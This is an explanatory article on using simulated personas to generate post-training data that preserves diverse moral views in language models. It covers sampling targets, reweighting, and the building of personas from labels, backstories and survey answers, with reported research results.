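# Generating AI training data from simulated personas to preserve diverse moral views

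## What persona-conditioned training data is and what it is meant to fix

Persona-conditioned data is training text that a language model writes as, or on behalf of, a particular person. The description of that person, called the persona, may be real or invented and may consist of demographic labels, a life story, survey answers or interview material. Developers train language models on a lot of text written by other models, and that text tends to repeat a few common outlooks on moral questions. One proposal for widening the range is to ask the generating model the same question many times, each time with a different persona, and train a new model on the answers.

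### Post-training and the text it uses

Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from a vast collection, much of it from the internet. This produces a base model, which continues a passage well but answers requests unreliably. Post-training then shapes how the model answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, says this second stage needs a moderate amount of computing power and a lot of labour, because people have to write example answers or judge the model's own.

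Developers can use persona-conditioned data in post-training, particularly for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and direct preference optimization (DPO). SFT trains a model on prompts with example answers, making it more likely to produce those answers. DPO uses preference triplets, each containing a prompt, a preferred answer and a dispreferred answer. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the dispreferred one, using a frozen copy of the starting model as the baseline. Older preference methods first train a separate reward model to score answers, then optimize against its scores. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, explains that DPO needs neither step. Developers often use SFT and DPO in sequence. For example, the open model family Olmo 3 goes through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

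Models now write much of this material because they are faster and cheaper than people. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), synthetic data has moved from a niche technique to a core part of post-training, and a small model can learn to follow instructions entirely from a stronger model's output. One version of Olmo 3 was trained in its SFT stage on about 2.3 million worked answers, all from two "teacher" models. For part of the DPO stage, GPT-4.1 judged 125,000 preference pairs, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). The developers of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash left their training algorithms unchanged and credit essentially all of their gains to better synthesised tasks and environments (*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, 2026). A program could verify the answers to those tasks. Moral dilemmas usually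 have no such answers, so filtering for correctness can't determine which views the data should contain.

### Why model-written text narrows

A developer who draws thousands of answers from a model gets the most probable ones over and over. *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) points out that the model keeps no memory from one batch to the next, so it cannot avoid what it has already written. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), models that had to choose evenly among several options returned the same option in more than 94% of calls. Preference training makes the repetition worse, because annotators tend to favour typical answers even among equally correct ones, and *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) traces this bias into the reward. A new model trained on such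 text gives the common answers an even higher probability, and its output may train the next model. If synthetic text replaces real text in every generation, variety shrinks towards zero, according to *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026), and marginalised communities may be the first to disappear from the data. Adding synthetic text to a stock of real text is much more stable.

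Researchers disagree about how little language models' answers vary. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) drew 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended questions and compared them by converting each answer into a vector. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's answers to one question exceeded 0.8, where 1 means identical. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that any two answers to one prompt share a topic and much of their wording. In its own test, 20% to 32% of pairs that expressed different ideas also exceeded 0.8. It still found that answers were concentrated, since 80.5% of 750 metaphors about time collected from 15 models compared time to a river. But the remaining metaphors varied widely, and changing the prompt reliably raised the measured diversity. This matters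 for personas because adding a persona changes the prompt.

Language models' moral judgments vary less than people's, both in their verdicts and in the reasons behind them. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) compared models' judgments of 1,618 everyday dilemmas from an online advice forum with those of forum members, and sorted the reasons into 60 values. The models' ten most frequent values made up 81.6% of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for the members' own top ten. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of the members'. The models' verdicts matched the forum's well where members agreed, but where members split almost evenly, models often settled on a single verdict, usually that the behaviour was acceptable. One forum's members don't represent humanity, but persona-conditioned data is meant to fix large gaps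 like this on the cases where people disagree most.

### One prompt, three answers

An invented example of a prompt is "My mother can no longer live alone. Should I give up my job to look after her?"

| Persona in the prompt | Answer |
|---|---|
| None | Only you can decide this. Think about your own well-being and your finances, and find out what respite care is available. |
| A bus driver of 61 who nursed his father at home | Yes, if you can manage on less money. She looked after you when you could do nothing for yourself. |
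| A hospital nurse of 35 with two young children | No. Your children live on your wage. Find her a good home nearby and visit every day. |

The answers differ in their verdicts and in their moral grounds, the reasons people give for a judgment. The persona-free answer rests on the asker's freedom to choose, the bus driver's on gratitude and the nurse's on a duty to dependants. A developer can turn each answer into an SFT example. If the persona stays in the prompt, the new model learns to answer as the person described there. If the developer removes the persona, the new model is trained on several different answers to the same question and may learn to vary its own. For DPO, the developer can pair answers. *PERSONA* (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2024) paired a persona-free answer with a version rewritten for a simulated person.

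The table also shows how easily the method could go wrong. It contains no evidence that bus drivers who have nursed a parent think this way. No model wrote any of it, but the same objection would apply if one had, because a plausible answer is not evidence that real people in that position would give it.

### Three senses of a pluralistic model

A pluralistic model can represent many values and perspectives, but the term covers several abilities. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates all three with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets.

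An Overton pluralistic model is meant to present all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", a political science term for the ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Asked about car-free streets, the model would set out the case for expanding them broadly, for expanding them with exemptions and for keeping current access. This approach suits advice, but somebody has to decide which answers are reasonable, and a poorly chosen set makes weak positions look as sound as strong ones.

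Under steerable pluralism, a model should answer a question according to a requested value, school of thought or group perspective. For example, a user might ask it to put access for people with limited mobility first when reasoning about streets. Researchers measure steerability by comparing the model's answers with those of people who hold the viewpoint. They can't rely only on whether the answers change, because naming a group can change them a lot and still produce a stereotype.

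The distributional sense concerns proportions. If 50% of a population would expand the streets broadly, 30% would want exemptions and 20% would keep things as they are, the model's answers over many draws should fall in the same shares. In symbols,

*P*<sub>M</sub>(*y* | *x*, *g*) ≈ *P*<sub>H</sub>(*y* | *x*, *g*),

where the left side is the model's probability of answer *y* to question *x* and the right side is the share of people in population *g* who give it. This helps anyone who wants to simulate a survey. It also reproduces harmful opinions as often as people hold them, and for a general assistant with users everywhere it is unclear which population should be the target.

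A model can preserve diverse moral views in one sense and fail in another. If 1% of people hold a certain view and a model never expresses it, the model's proportions can still be almost perfect even though it leaves out part of the range. Matching the population average can hide larger errors. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of two equally large groups, one of which chooses option A 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that swaps the two groups' rates matches the overall population exactly, at 50%, but is wrong about each group by 60 percentage points. A developer therefore has to specify which sense is the goal before choosing personas.

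Ordinary post-training appears to damage distributional pluralism. Sorensen and colleagues compared base models with their post-trained versions on international survey questions, using a distance that is 0 when the model's answers match a population's exactly. For Gemma 7B, the distance from American respondents rose from 0.36 to 0.52. The distance also rose in nearly all of their other comparisons.

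### Fidelity and transfer

The case for persona-conditioned data rests on two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first, fidelity, is that simulated people resemble the real ones in their answers, in how much they vary among themselves and in the reasons they give. The second, transfer, is that training preserves the diversity in the data, so that the finished model can express it.

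A persona by itself may not be enough to make a model's answers reflect people's views. When Russo and colleagues gave models an age and a gender to speak from, the models matched human judgments slightly less well than the best models without personas. Supplying the values that people invoke on each topic improved the match by 64.3%. Gains can also be uneven. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, steered models towards the opinions of particular countries by adding example answers that the model itself had inferred to fit together. Accuracy rose on average, with large gains for Turkey and Jordan, but it did not improve significantly for Nigeria or Russia, and it fell for Brazil.

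*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest case of fidelity without transfer. It used language models to turn each person's answers to a large international values survey into realistic scenarios with a preferred and a dispreferred reply. The survey answers came from 100 real respondents in each of 20 countries and produced about 500,000 preference triplets. In the five countries examined, the spread of values among respondents in the synthetic data stayed close to the spread in the survey. A simple classifier could identify a respondent's country 78% of the time from the synthetic data and 89.4% of the time from the survey answers, compared with 20% by chance. Because the survey recorded positions but not arguments, these results are good evidence that the synthetic data preserved people's answers and their spread, but little evidence that it preserved their reasons.

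Agarwal and colleagues then trained a separate model for each of the five countries. Every model moved closer to its country's cultural profile, with errors falling by 15.7% to 27.7%. But the models remained much more alike than the countries are, even though the training data differed between countries. They kept only about 18% of the variation between the countries' profiles after DPO, and about 30% after SFT.

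Training can also transfer personas that misrepresent the people they are based on. If every simulated farmer, imam and student in a data set were a caricature, reduced to little more than the group's most distinctive traits, a model could still learn all of them perfectly. It would then score well on any measure that only counts different answers, but the people it claimed to represent would not recognise themselves. Training can preserve a voice that no real person has. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave a small model a mystical, effusive manner and trained each new model on its predecessor's output. With enough examples, the manner lasted through at least 20 rounds of supervised finetuning (SFT). It generally grew stronger only when they repeatedly applied direct preference optimization (DPO) to the same model. The experiment followed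 one voice at a time, and preserving a whole range of voices may be harder.

Transfer seems to depend on both the data and the method. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured how much the meaning of Olmo 3's answers varied after each training stage. The version that learned from two teachers lost 62% of the base model's diversity in SFT, and by the end of training it had lost 78% on a set of value-laden questions. A second version, trained on more varied sources, had lost only 38% by the end of SFT. Preference training with DPO then removed another 23 points, which erased most of the benefit of the broader data, and the two versions finished with 38% and 34% of the original diversity. Preference training can make a majority view almost completely dominant, so rare views need particular care at that stage.

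Training can avoid this loss. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned base models on more than 40 sources of varied data, including many answers from identifiable individuals, to predict each next answer from the earlier ones. On multiple-choice tasks from sources not used in training, the tuned models predicted answers better than the base models in 14 of 15 comparisons. Much of the data came from real people, so the result shows that a model can learn the variety in human answers through training. This leaves open whether data from simulated people would work as well.

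A developer first decides whom to simulate and in what proportions, then builds the personas and generates the examples. Before training, the developer checks whether the simulated answers hold up when the wording changes, which groups the model simulates worst, where it falls back on stereotypes, and whether it gives a group's reasons as well as its conclusions. The developer also asks members of the simulated communities what they make of the result. The developer then picks a training method and measures which views the finished model can express. Even a good result leaves open whether simulated people should stand in for real people who could have taken part.

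## Choosing whom to simulate and in what proportions

The first decision is the target distribution, meaning which people the personas should resemble and how many there should be of each kind. Researchers often leave this vague, which makes it impossible to check whether the personas are representative. *Whose Personae?* (2025), a review of persona experiments, found that 43% of the papers it reviewed aimed to represent an undifferentiated "general population".

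Suppose groups A, B and C make up 90%, 9% and 1% of a population. The table shows how five possible targets would divide 300 personas among the groups.

| Target | A | B | C | Sense of pluralism it serves best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census proportions | 270 | 27 | 3 | Distributional |
| Equal numbers per group | 100 | 100 | 100 | Steerable |
| At least 30 per group | 240 | 30 | 30 | Steerable, or distributional after reweighting |
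| Support coverage | varies | varies | varies | Overton |
| Sampling by moral outlook | varies | varies | varies | Distributional or Overton |

The last two targets are defined by views, so they don't specify how many personas each group should have. Support coverage means choosing personas so that every existing view appears at least somewhere, however rare it is. The alternative, density matching, means choosing them so that each view appears as often as it does in the population. Census proportions are an indirect attempt at density matching, and they succeed only if personas that match the population's demographics also match its distribution of views.

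### Census proportions

NVIDIA's Nemotron-Personas is a family of persona datasets with about 53 million personas for seven countries. Meyer and Corneil, in *Designing Nemotron-Personas*, describe four stages for creating a persona. First, a program draws scores for the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and turns each score into a short description. Second, a statistical model built from census tables and similar records draws age, education, occupation, marital status and place together, so that the combinations resemble those in real populations. Third, a language model adds a cultural background, skills, ambitions and hobbies. Fourth, a language model writes nine descriptions of the person, on subjects such as work, money, health and food.

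Meyer and Corneil argue that synthetic data with the wrong demographics over-represents some groups and gets their cultural context wrong. NVIDIA uses the personas throughout the post-training of its Nemotron 3 Super model, for example to simulate users who ask for help with a task. Most of these uses vary who is asking, so success there is no evidence about whether personas can also vary the moral views in the answers.

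If personas follow census proportions, anyone can compare them with public statistics, and the developer doesn't have to decide which groups deserve extra places. But official statistics cover only some of the ways people differ. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas-USA-Extended* (2025) has fields for age, sex, education, occupation, marital status and postcode, but none for religion, politics or moral views. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas-India-Extended* does follow statistics on religion, and *Nemotron-Personas-Singapore-Extended* follows statistics on ethnicity. The American version also assumes that occupation doesn't depend on postcode once age, sex and education are known, so among people alike in those three respects, farmers would be as common in a city as in the countryside.

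Cleaning the data can shift the proportions again. Castricato and colleagues built 1,586 personas from census records of individual Americans and used GPT-4 to filter out inconsistent profiles, which removed about 8.5% of all profiles. This removes nonsense, but it could also remove profiles of real people whose lives a language model would rate as unlikely.

Personas that match a population's demographics exactly may still give the wrong mix of opinions. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), two personas of the same sex, age group, education and region chose an identical pair of answers 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for two real Koreans matched in the same way. On the one question that clearly divided opinion, the personas ranked demographic groups in the same order as a human survey in 10 of 22 comparisons, about what guessing would achieve.

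### How small groups go missing

A random sample can easily leave out a small group altogether. If a group is 1% of the population, each draw misses it with probability 0.99. The probability that 100 independent draws all miss it is

0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.37.

If a group makes up 1% of a population, more than a third of random samples of 100 people contain nobody from the group. Another 37% contain exactly one member, who cannot show how members disagree with each other. A developer needs 299 draws for a 95% chance of including at least one member. If there are ten separate groups of 1% each, a sample of 100 has only about a 1% chance of including all ten.

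Stratified sampling can ensure that a small group is represented, but only if the developer stratifies by the trait that defines the group. The developer divides the population into cells, such as women over 60 with a degree, and fills each cell in proportion to its size. Agarwal and colleagues stratified their 100 respondents per country by sex, age and education. This guarantees the right number of older women, but not of a religious or ethnic minority, because the draw within each cell is still random. If a minority makes up 1% of the population and is spread evenly over the cells, a sample of 100 still has a 37% chance of missing it. The chance is about the same if all its members belong to one third of the population, where they are 3% of the people, because that third supplies about 33 draws and 0.97<sup>33</sup> is about 0.37.

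Equal numbers of personas per group would solve the problem and give a steerable model as many examples of a small community as of a large one. But it is hard to decide what counts as a group. Wu and Bodhwani point out that splitting one perspective into two can double its influence even though nobody has changed their mind. For example, if a developer lists Catholics, Protestants and Orthodox Christians separately but Muslims as one group, three quarters of the personas will be Christian.

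A guaranteed minimum is less sensitive to such choices, since large groups remain large. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) used twice as many personas as there were survey respondents in each of 14 combinations of sex and age, but never fewer than 200 or more than 600. The personas added to meet a minimum may still represent their group poorly, though. According to *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026), personas perform badly on rare and idiosyncratic answers, which matter most for minority opinions.

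Setting a minimum number of personas for each group does not add people who are missing from the source of personas. In *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates* (2026), the source contained nobody under 19, so every simulated teenager was 19. The survey's teenagers were aged 10 to 19, and only 15.5% of them were 19. The simulated answers for this group were off by about 12 percentage points.

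### Oversampling and reweighting

A developer can include extra members of a small group and still recover the population's proportions by giving each persona a weight equal to its group's share of the population divided by the group's share of the sample.

A developer might simulate 100 personas, 80 from a majority that makes up 99% of the population and 20 from a minority that makes up 1%. Each majority persona gets a weight of 0.99 / 0.80 = 1.2375, and each minority persona gets 0.01 / 0.20 = 0.05, so the weighted counts are 99 and 1, as in the population. If 8 of the 80 majority personas and 15 of the 20 minority personas think that adult children must house their parents, the raw share is 23%. The weighted share is (8 × 1.2375 + 15 × 0.05) / 100 = 10.65%, which matches a population where 10% of the majority and 75% of the minority hold this view. Weighting corrects the proportions while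 keeping all 20 minority personas in the data.

Weighting makes the overall estimate slightly less precise. A standard formula for the effective sample size, (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*², gives about 82, so the 100 weighted personas estimate the population average about as well as 82 unweighted ones.

The developer can multiply each example's contribution to the loss, the quantity that training reduces, by its persona's weight. Drawing 100 new examples according to the weights would be a mistake, because each draw would again have only a 1% chance of picking the minority. The weights matter most if the developer removes the personas from the prompts. If the personas stay in, the developer has little reason to reduce the influence of the minority's examples. The weights above make a minority example count for about a twenty-fifth as much as a majority one, and preference training already tends to wipe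 out rare answers.

### Sampling by moral outlook

Since demographics predict opinions poorly, a developer could sample the opinions themselves. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), each persona is a set of sentences based on survey answers about values, such as those showing a traditional or secular outlook. The researchers draw these value profiles from the population they want to simulate. This preserves a rare outlook even if the people who hold it share no demographic trait.

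*Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation* (2025) starts from a large stock of personas and selects those whose answers match people's. Every persona completes a questionnaire that real people have also completed. For a persona with answers *x*, the method then calculates

*w*(*x*) = *r*<sub>human</sub>(*x*) / *r*<sub>persona</sub>(*x*),

where the numerator is the estimated density of these answers among people and the denominator their density among the personas. If a pattern of answers is four times as common among people as among the personas, its weight is 4. The method first favours personas with high weights. It then uses optimal transport, a technique for pairing two sets of points at the lowest total distance, to match the selection more closely to the human answers. This is density matching applied directly to views. But if people give a pattern of answers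 that no persona gives, there is nothing to select.

When personas are sampled by outlook, models rely too heavily on the values stated in the prompt. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) compared how well different kinds of information predict survey answers. Personal values accounted for 37.1% of the predictability of people's answers, compared with 52.9% for Gemini's and 69.9% for GPT-5-mini's. A persona that values equality will therefore favour redistribution more reliably than a real person with the same value would. Even if the personas cover the full set of views, they could be much too consistent. The method also cannot sample outlooks that the questionnaire doesn't cover.

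### Support coverage and Persona Generators

Density matching can lose even views that are not very rare. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, a model drops an answer that 10% of a group would choose, yet misplaces only 10% of the probability. *Persona Generators* (Paglieri, Cross and colleagues, 2026) makes support coverage the main goal for this reason. The paper focuses mostly on testing AI products, where a few unusual users can cause the worst failures, but the same goal suits a developer who wants rare moral views to appear in training data.

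The team at Google DeepMind searched for a program that could write a varied set of personas for any situation, instead of writing a fixed set themselves. The search had the following steps.

1. **Questionnaire.** Gemini 2.5 Pro turned a short description of a situation into a fuller context, two or three "diversity axes" and a set of statements that a persona could agree or disagree with on a five-point scale. One questionnaire imagined mass job losses to AI in 2035, and its axes were how much of a threat and how much of an opportunity people saw. The team made 50 questionnaires and kept 10 of them for the final test.

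2. **Two-stage generator.** The program receives the context, the axes and the number of personas wanted. In the first stage a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B, writes brief outlines one after another and decides where each person stands on the axes. Because it writes them in sequence, it can make each outline different from the earlier ones. In the second stage it expands all the outlines into full personas in parallel.

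3. **Simulation.** Gemma answers the questionnaire as each persona. Before choosing an answer it considers what kind of situation this is, what kind of person the persona is and what such a person would do. The average answer on each axis turns the persona into a point in a space with two or three dimensions.

4. **Evolutionary search.** AlphaEvolve, a system that improves programs by repeated mutation and selection, started from three simple generators. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote their code, including the prompts and the rules for choosing positions on the axes. After each change the new generator wrote 25 personas per questionnaire, and the search kept the versions that scored best. It ran for 500 rounds and took about three days.

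Six measures of diversity guided the search:

- coverage, the share of random points in the space that lie close to at least one persona;
- the volume of the smallest convex shape that contains all the personas;
- the average distance between personas;
- the distance between the two most similar personas;
- the radius of the largest empty region;
- the KL divergence from an evenly spread reference set. KL divergence measures the mismatch between two distributions and is 0 when they are identical.

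A generator could score well on any one of these measures and still produce a poor set of personas. For example, a few extreme personas would enclose a large volume but leave the middle empty.

On the 10 test questionnaires, the best generator covered 82% of the space with 25 personas, compared with 73% for a random selection from Nemotron-Personas. With 100 personas and a stricter standard of closeness, the figures were 59% and 31%. However, the volume enclosed by the Nemotron-Personas selection fell from 0.24 to 0.08 when the number of personas rose from 25 to 100. Adding random draws should increase that volume, so the comparison at 100 personas deserves some caution.

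A spread-out population might still be unlike any real one, so Paglieri and colleagues compared 100 personas from each method with 1,000 real people's answers to a Big Five personality questionnaire.

| Method | Personas within the human range | Human range covered | KL divergence from human answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best persona generator | 98.0% | 62.9% | 0.99 |
| Prompt asking for diversity | 100% | 54.1% | 2.16 |
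| Nemotron-Personas | 100% | 51.5% | 3.00 |
| Names only | 100% | 28.1% | 5.03 |

The personas built for coverage also matched the human proportions most closely, even compared with Nemotron-Personas, which follows census statistics. Paglieri and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle to both coverage and realism is that models bunch around agreeable, stereotypical answers. Their explanation is plausible, and the result is the best evidence so far that broader coverage doesn't have to make personas less realistic. But the human answers came from an online personality test, whose users are not a representative sample of the American population that Nemotron-Personas is meant to match. The experiment also has no error bars, and even the best method missed over a third of the human range.

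The evidence is even weaker for moral views. Two equally conscientious people can disagree completely about abortion or what they owe their parents, so measuring personality traits does not measure moral views. A language model generates the axes for each new situation, so any outlook it leaves out gets no axis. Some personas also contain their own scores. One describes a former electrician who rates his sense of threat from AI at 0.91, on the same axis that the questionnaire measures. His answers show that Gemma can follow a number in the persona, but they are not evidence of how electricians think.

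The check on realism has a similar weakness, because it used three language models and no human judges. The models judged 93.0% to 99.2% of 1,000 personas to be realistic. Wu and Bodhwani recommend pairing coverage, the share of real views that a model includes, with validity, the share of its views that real people hold. A language model can spot an incoherent description, but finding out whether anyone holds the view requires asking people.

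Paglieri and colleagues add that a developer can resample a population with full coverage to match any target density, as in the reweighting example above. Resampling works only if the developer knows how common each view is and the personas who hold rare views are accurate.

### Who decides, and which views belong

Someone decides the distribution of personas, even if the decision is never stated. Statistical offices choose census categories, survey designers choose questions, and in Persona Generators the axes along which personas vary come from a language model. The developer then picks among these sources and decides what to filter out. None of these steps requires consulting the people whom the personas represent. A general assistant also lacks the obvious target population that a simulated national survey has. Wu and Bodhwani note that protecting minorities, reproducing population frequencies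 and helping the worst-served group can each justify different weights. The choice of weights is partly moral, and the developer should state it and give reasons.

The hardest case is a view that many people hold and many others consider unjust, such as the view that men have a greater right to jobs than women. Agarwal and colleagues included such views. If a survey respondent said this, or said that bribery can be justified, their method generated examples defending that position. They left others to decide how to handle the result.

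The case for faithful inclusion is that a data set misrepresents a country if its makers delete the opinions they dislike, and users cannot see what is missing. Deletion also makes the makers' morality the standard for everyone else, which is the kind of narrowing that persona-conditioned data is supposed to fix. In practice, a model that cannot express the case for unequal rights will predict surveys badly and be little help to a woman preparing to argue with relatives who hold that view. But pre-training has already exposed the model to such views, so it may be able to describe them without further examples, which weakens this practical argument.

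The case for excluding some personas is that their examples can teach a model to give harmful advice. Agarwal and colleagues told the generating model to argue strongly for the respondent's position, and DPO then makes that answer more likely than the opposing one. If the respondent favors hiring men over women, the model may learn to advise an employer to hire the man. This would harm a woman who took no part in the conversation and might have answered the survey the opposite way. Widespread agreement with the advice would not make it fair to her. Proportional sampling makes the problem worse where such views are common, because it produces more of these examples.

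One possible filter is to require a minimum level of support, which Sorensen and colleagues suggest as a way to define the reasonable answers for an Overton pluralistic model. But this is poorly suited to filtering out harmful views. A 5% threshold would admit support for unequal job rights wherever at least 5% of people hold that view. It would exclude the outlook of a religious community that is 1% of the population, even if its most unusual belief were a harmless one, such as that nobody should eat root vegetables. To filter for harm, developers have to judge what a view would do to people, and they will have to defend that judgement openly.

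The better approach is to decide whether to include a discriminatory view based on how the model will be used. A survey simulator should include the view at its real frequency, or its results will be wrong. A general assistant that gives advice in its own voice should not learn to recommend discrimination, however common the view is. A steerable model can learn the view as the opinion of a described person if the persona stays in the prompt. Even then, a developer may have the model refuse some requests, since a user could ask for a persona just to get discriminatory advice.

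Including a view in the data also doesn't guarantee that the model will adopt it. After Agarwal and colleagues trained models on their data, the models moved closer to their countries on most cultural dimensions, but on gender equality they hardly changed on average. The researchers suggest that earlier safety training may have resisted the change. If so, the companies that trained the original models had already partly decided which views the models would adopt.

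## Building a persona from labels, life stories, survey answers or interviews

After choosing whom to simulate, the developer decides how much to tell the model about each person. A line of demographic labels costs almost nothing, while a two-hour interview with a real person costs tens of dollars. Extra information helps less than you might expect, and some kinds make the simulated answers worse.

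### Labels

A persona made of labels, for an invented hospital nurse, might read:

> You are a 35-year-old woman from Ohio. You are a hospital nurse, married with two children, Catholic and a Democrat.

This places the nurse in several groups but includes nothing specific to her. The model has to predict her views from whatever its training text associates with those groups.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues made this approach popular with *Out of One, Many* (2023). They gave GPT-3 short first-person descriptions of real respondents to American election surveys, then compared the model's answers with the respondents' own. They were looking for "algorithmic fidelity", which means that a model links ideas, attitudes and social circumstances in the same ways as the human groups it imitates. In such a model, the right labels would be enough to bring out any group's views. Their results were encouraging,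 but *More Is Not More* (Yao, 2026) cites later studies in which simulated respondents varied too little. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), a study of attitudes to retirement, agents given seven labels stayed close to the population average and missed the extremes. They also answered financial knowledge questions almost perfectly, while real respondents made mistakes or said they didn't know.

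Labels can seem more useful than they are. Wang, Shan and Ku (2026), in *Necessary for What?*, gave eleven models eight of a respondent's earlier survey answers and asked them to predict the others. They then added 15 demographic labels, either the respondent's own or those of someone chosen at random. The respondent's own labels hardly improved predictions of individual answers, cutting a standard measure of error by 3% in one American survey and 1% in another. They helped more with differences between groups. In the first survey, the median model reproduced 22.6% of the real differences without labels and 41.8% with them.

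But the models' answers depended mostly on the labels. Respondents who earned at least $100,000 were 45 percentage points more likely than those who earned $30,000 to $50,000 to own investments such as stocks outside retirement accounts. When Wang and colleagues shuffled the labels among respondents, the simulated answers differed by 51 points between these two income labels, but by 2 points when grouped by respondents' actual incomes. A developer who only checks whether simulated groups differ in the expected ways would miss this reliance on labels.

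Labels are particularly weak on attitudes, which matter most for moral views. The median language model reproduced 76% of group differences in circumstances, such as debts and savings, but only 22% of those in attitudes. For example, Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government isn't responsible for providing an adequate retirement income, but seven of the eleven models predicted that atheists would be more likely to say so. Wang and colleagues also trained an ordinary statistical model on other people's answers to the same questions. Given the same inputs as the language models, it reproduced 77% of the attitude differences, so the inputs contained useful information that the language models didn't use.

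### Backstories

A backstory for the same nurse might begin:

> I grew up over my parents' bakery in Toledo, the eldest of four. When Grandma had her stroke, Mom closed the shop to look after her, and we never got the money back. I think I became a nurse because of that year.

A story can suggest a view without stating it. This one gives the nurse a reason to doubt that anyone should leave a job to care for a parent.

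In *Anthology*, the method that Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024), in *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*, introduced, a language model writes the stories itself. The team collected about 10,000 of them by giving models an open prompt such as "Tell me about yourself". They used base models, because post-trained ones gave short, evasive answers in a single helpful voice. Since nobody specifies in advance who is speaking, the developer must then find stories that suit the target population:

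1. The model answers demographic questions as each persona, several times over. This gives a probability for each trait, since a story may leave someone's age or education open.
2. For each pair of a real survey respondent *i* and a persona *j*, the method multiplies the probabilities that the persona has the respondent's traits: *w*(*i*, *j*) = ∏<sub>*l*</sub> *P*(*d*<sub>*jl*</sub> = *t*<sub>*il*</sub>). Here *t*<sub>*il*</sub> is the respondent's trait number *l* and *d*<sub>*jl*</sub> is the persona's answer about that trait. If a respondent is a woman over 65 with a degree, and a persona gives those three answers 90%, 70% and 50% of the time, the weight is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.315.
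3. Greedy matching gives each respondent the persona with the highest weight, even if several respondents share it. The alternative uses each persona at most once and maximises the total weight.
4. The developer adds the respondent's labels to the story, and the model answers the survey.

Moon and colleagues compared the results with Pew Research Center surveys. Their main measure was the Wasserstein distance, which is how far answers would have to move along the scale, on average, for the simulated distribution to match the human one. For Llama 3 70B and a survey on food and biomedical issues, greedy matching gave a distance of 0.227, and two formats that used only labels gave 0.238 and 0.254. Randomly matched stories gave 0.270, so a story from the wrong sort of person can be worse than labels alone. Even the best result was far from the 0.057 that separated two random halves of the human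 sample. Across two models and three surveys, greedily matched stories beat both label formats in four of six comparisons, and a plain biography built from labels did better in the other two.

The method was less accurate for some groups, including those with fewer suitable stories. In the same survey, the distance was 0.233 for White respondents, 0.311 for all other racial groups together, and 0.303 for people over 65. Backstories still did slightly better than labels for all of these groups. Moon and colleagues explain that a small group has fewer stories to choose from even when its share of the pool is correct, so its matches are poorer. They suggest generating extra stories for small groups. Greedy matching may also give the same story to many members of a minority, so that the group is represented by only a few stories.

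Later methods try to make the stories longer and more believable. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025) replaces the single question with a simulated interview over many turns, and a second model checks the answers for consistency. *SYNTHIA* (Rahimzadeh, Moosavi Monazzah and colleagues, 2025) instead has a model turn a real user's public posts on the social network Bluesky into a first-person story. An AI judge found contradictions in 18% of these stories, compared with 63% of Anthology's. One Anthology story places *The Lion King* and *Mary Poppins* at around the same time, though the films came out 30 years apart.

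Synthia's personas contained fewer contradictions than Anthology's but were only modestly more accurate. Averaged over nine combinations of models, their distance from human answers in one Pew survey was 0.38, compared with 0.43 for Anthology's. In another survey, both scored 0.35. Personas written by people contained even fewer contradictions, at 4%, yet in a preliminary test on the first survey they were further from human answers than either. Rahimzadeh and colleagues also had to leave out users with fewer than 100 posts in two years, so the method can't draw on people who seldom write in public.

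Letting a model invent a persona's details can also make simulated opinions less accurate. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) found that simulated opinions became more skewed as models wrote more of each persona. Simulations using one type of model-written persona predicted a Democratic sweep in the 2024 American presidential election, which the Republican candidate won. Wang and colleagues saw a similar effect when they replaced respondents' own labels with personas from Nemotron. Using four fields from each persona slightly improved estimates of public opinion, but using nine, including exact age, occupation and city, produced larger errors than using no persona.

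### Survey answers

Survey answers give the model details that come from a real person. The nurse's might include:

> Adult children should care for elderly parents at home: *disagree somewhat*. Most people can be trusted: *agree*. $50 today or $70 in a month: *$70 in a month*.

A simulated copy of one real person is often called a digital twin. Toubia, Gui and colleagues created *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a public data set for building such twins, from more than 2,000 Americans' answers to over 500 questions. Answering took an average of 145 minutes over four sessions. More than half of the questions concern personality, and others test reasoning or ask about economic choices. In the first evaluation, the twins had an accuracy of 72% on questions the model hadn't seen. This was 88% of the consistency between people's own answers when they answered the same questions twice. But the researchers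 didn't check whether simpler personas would have done as well.

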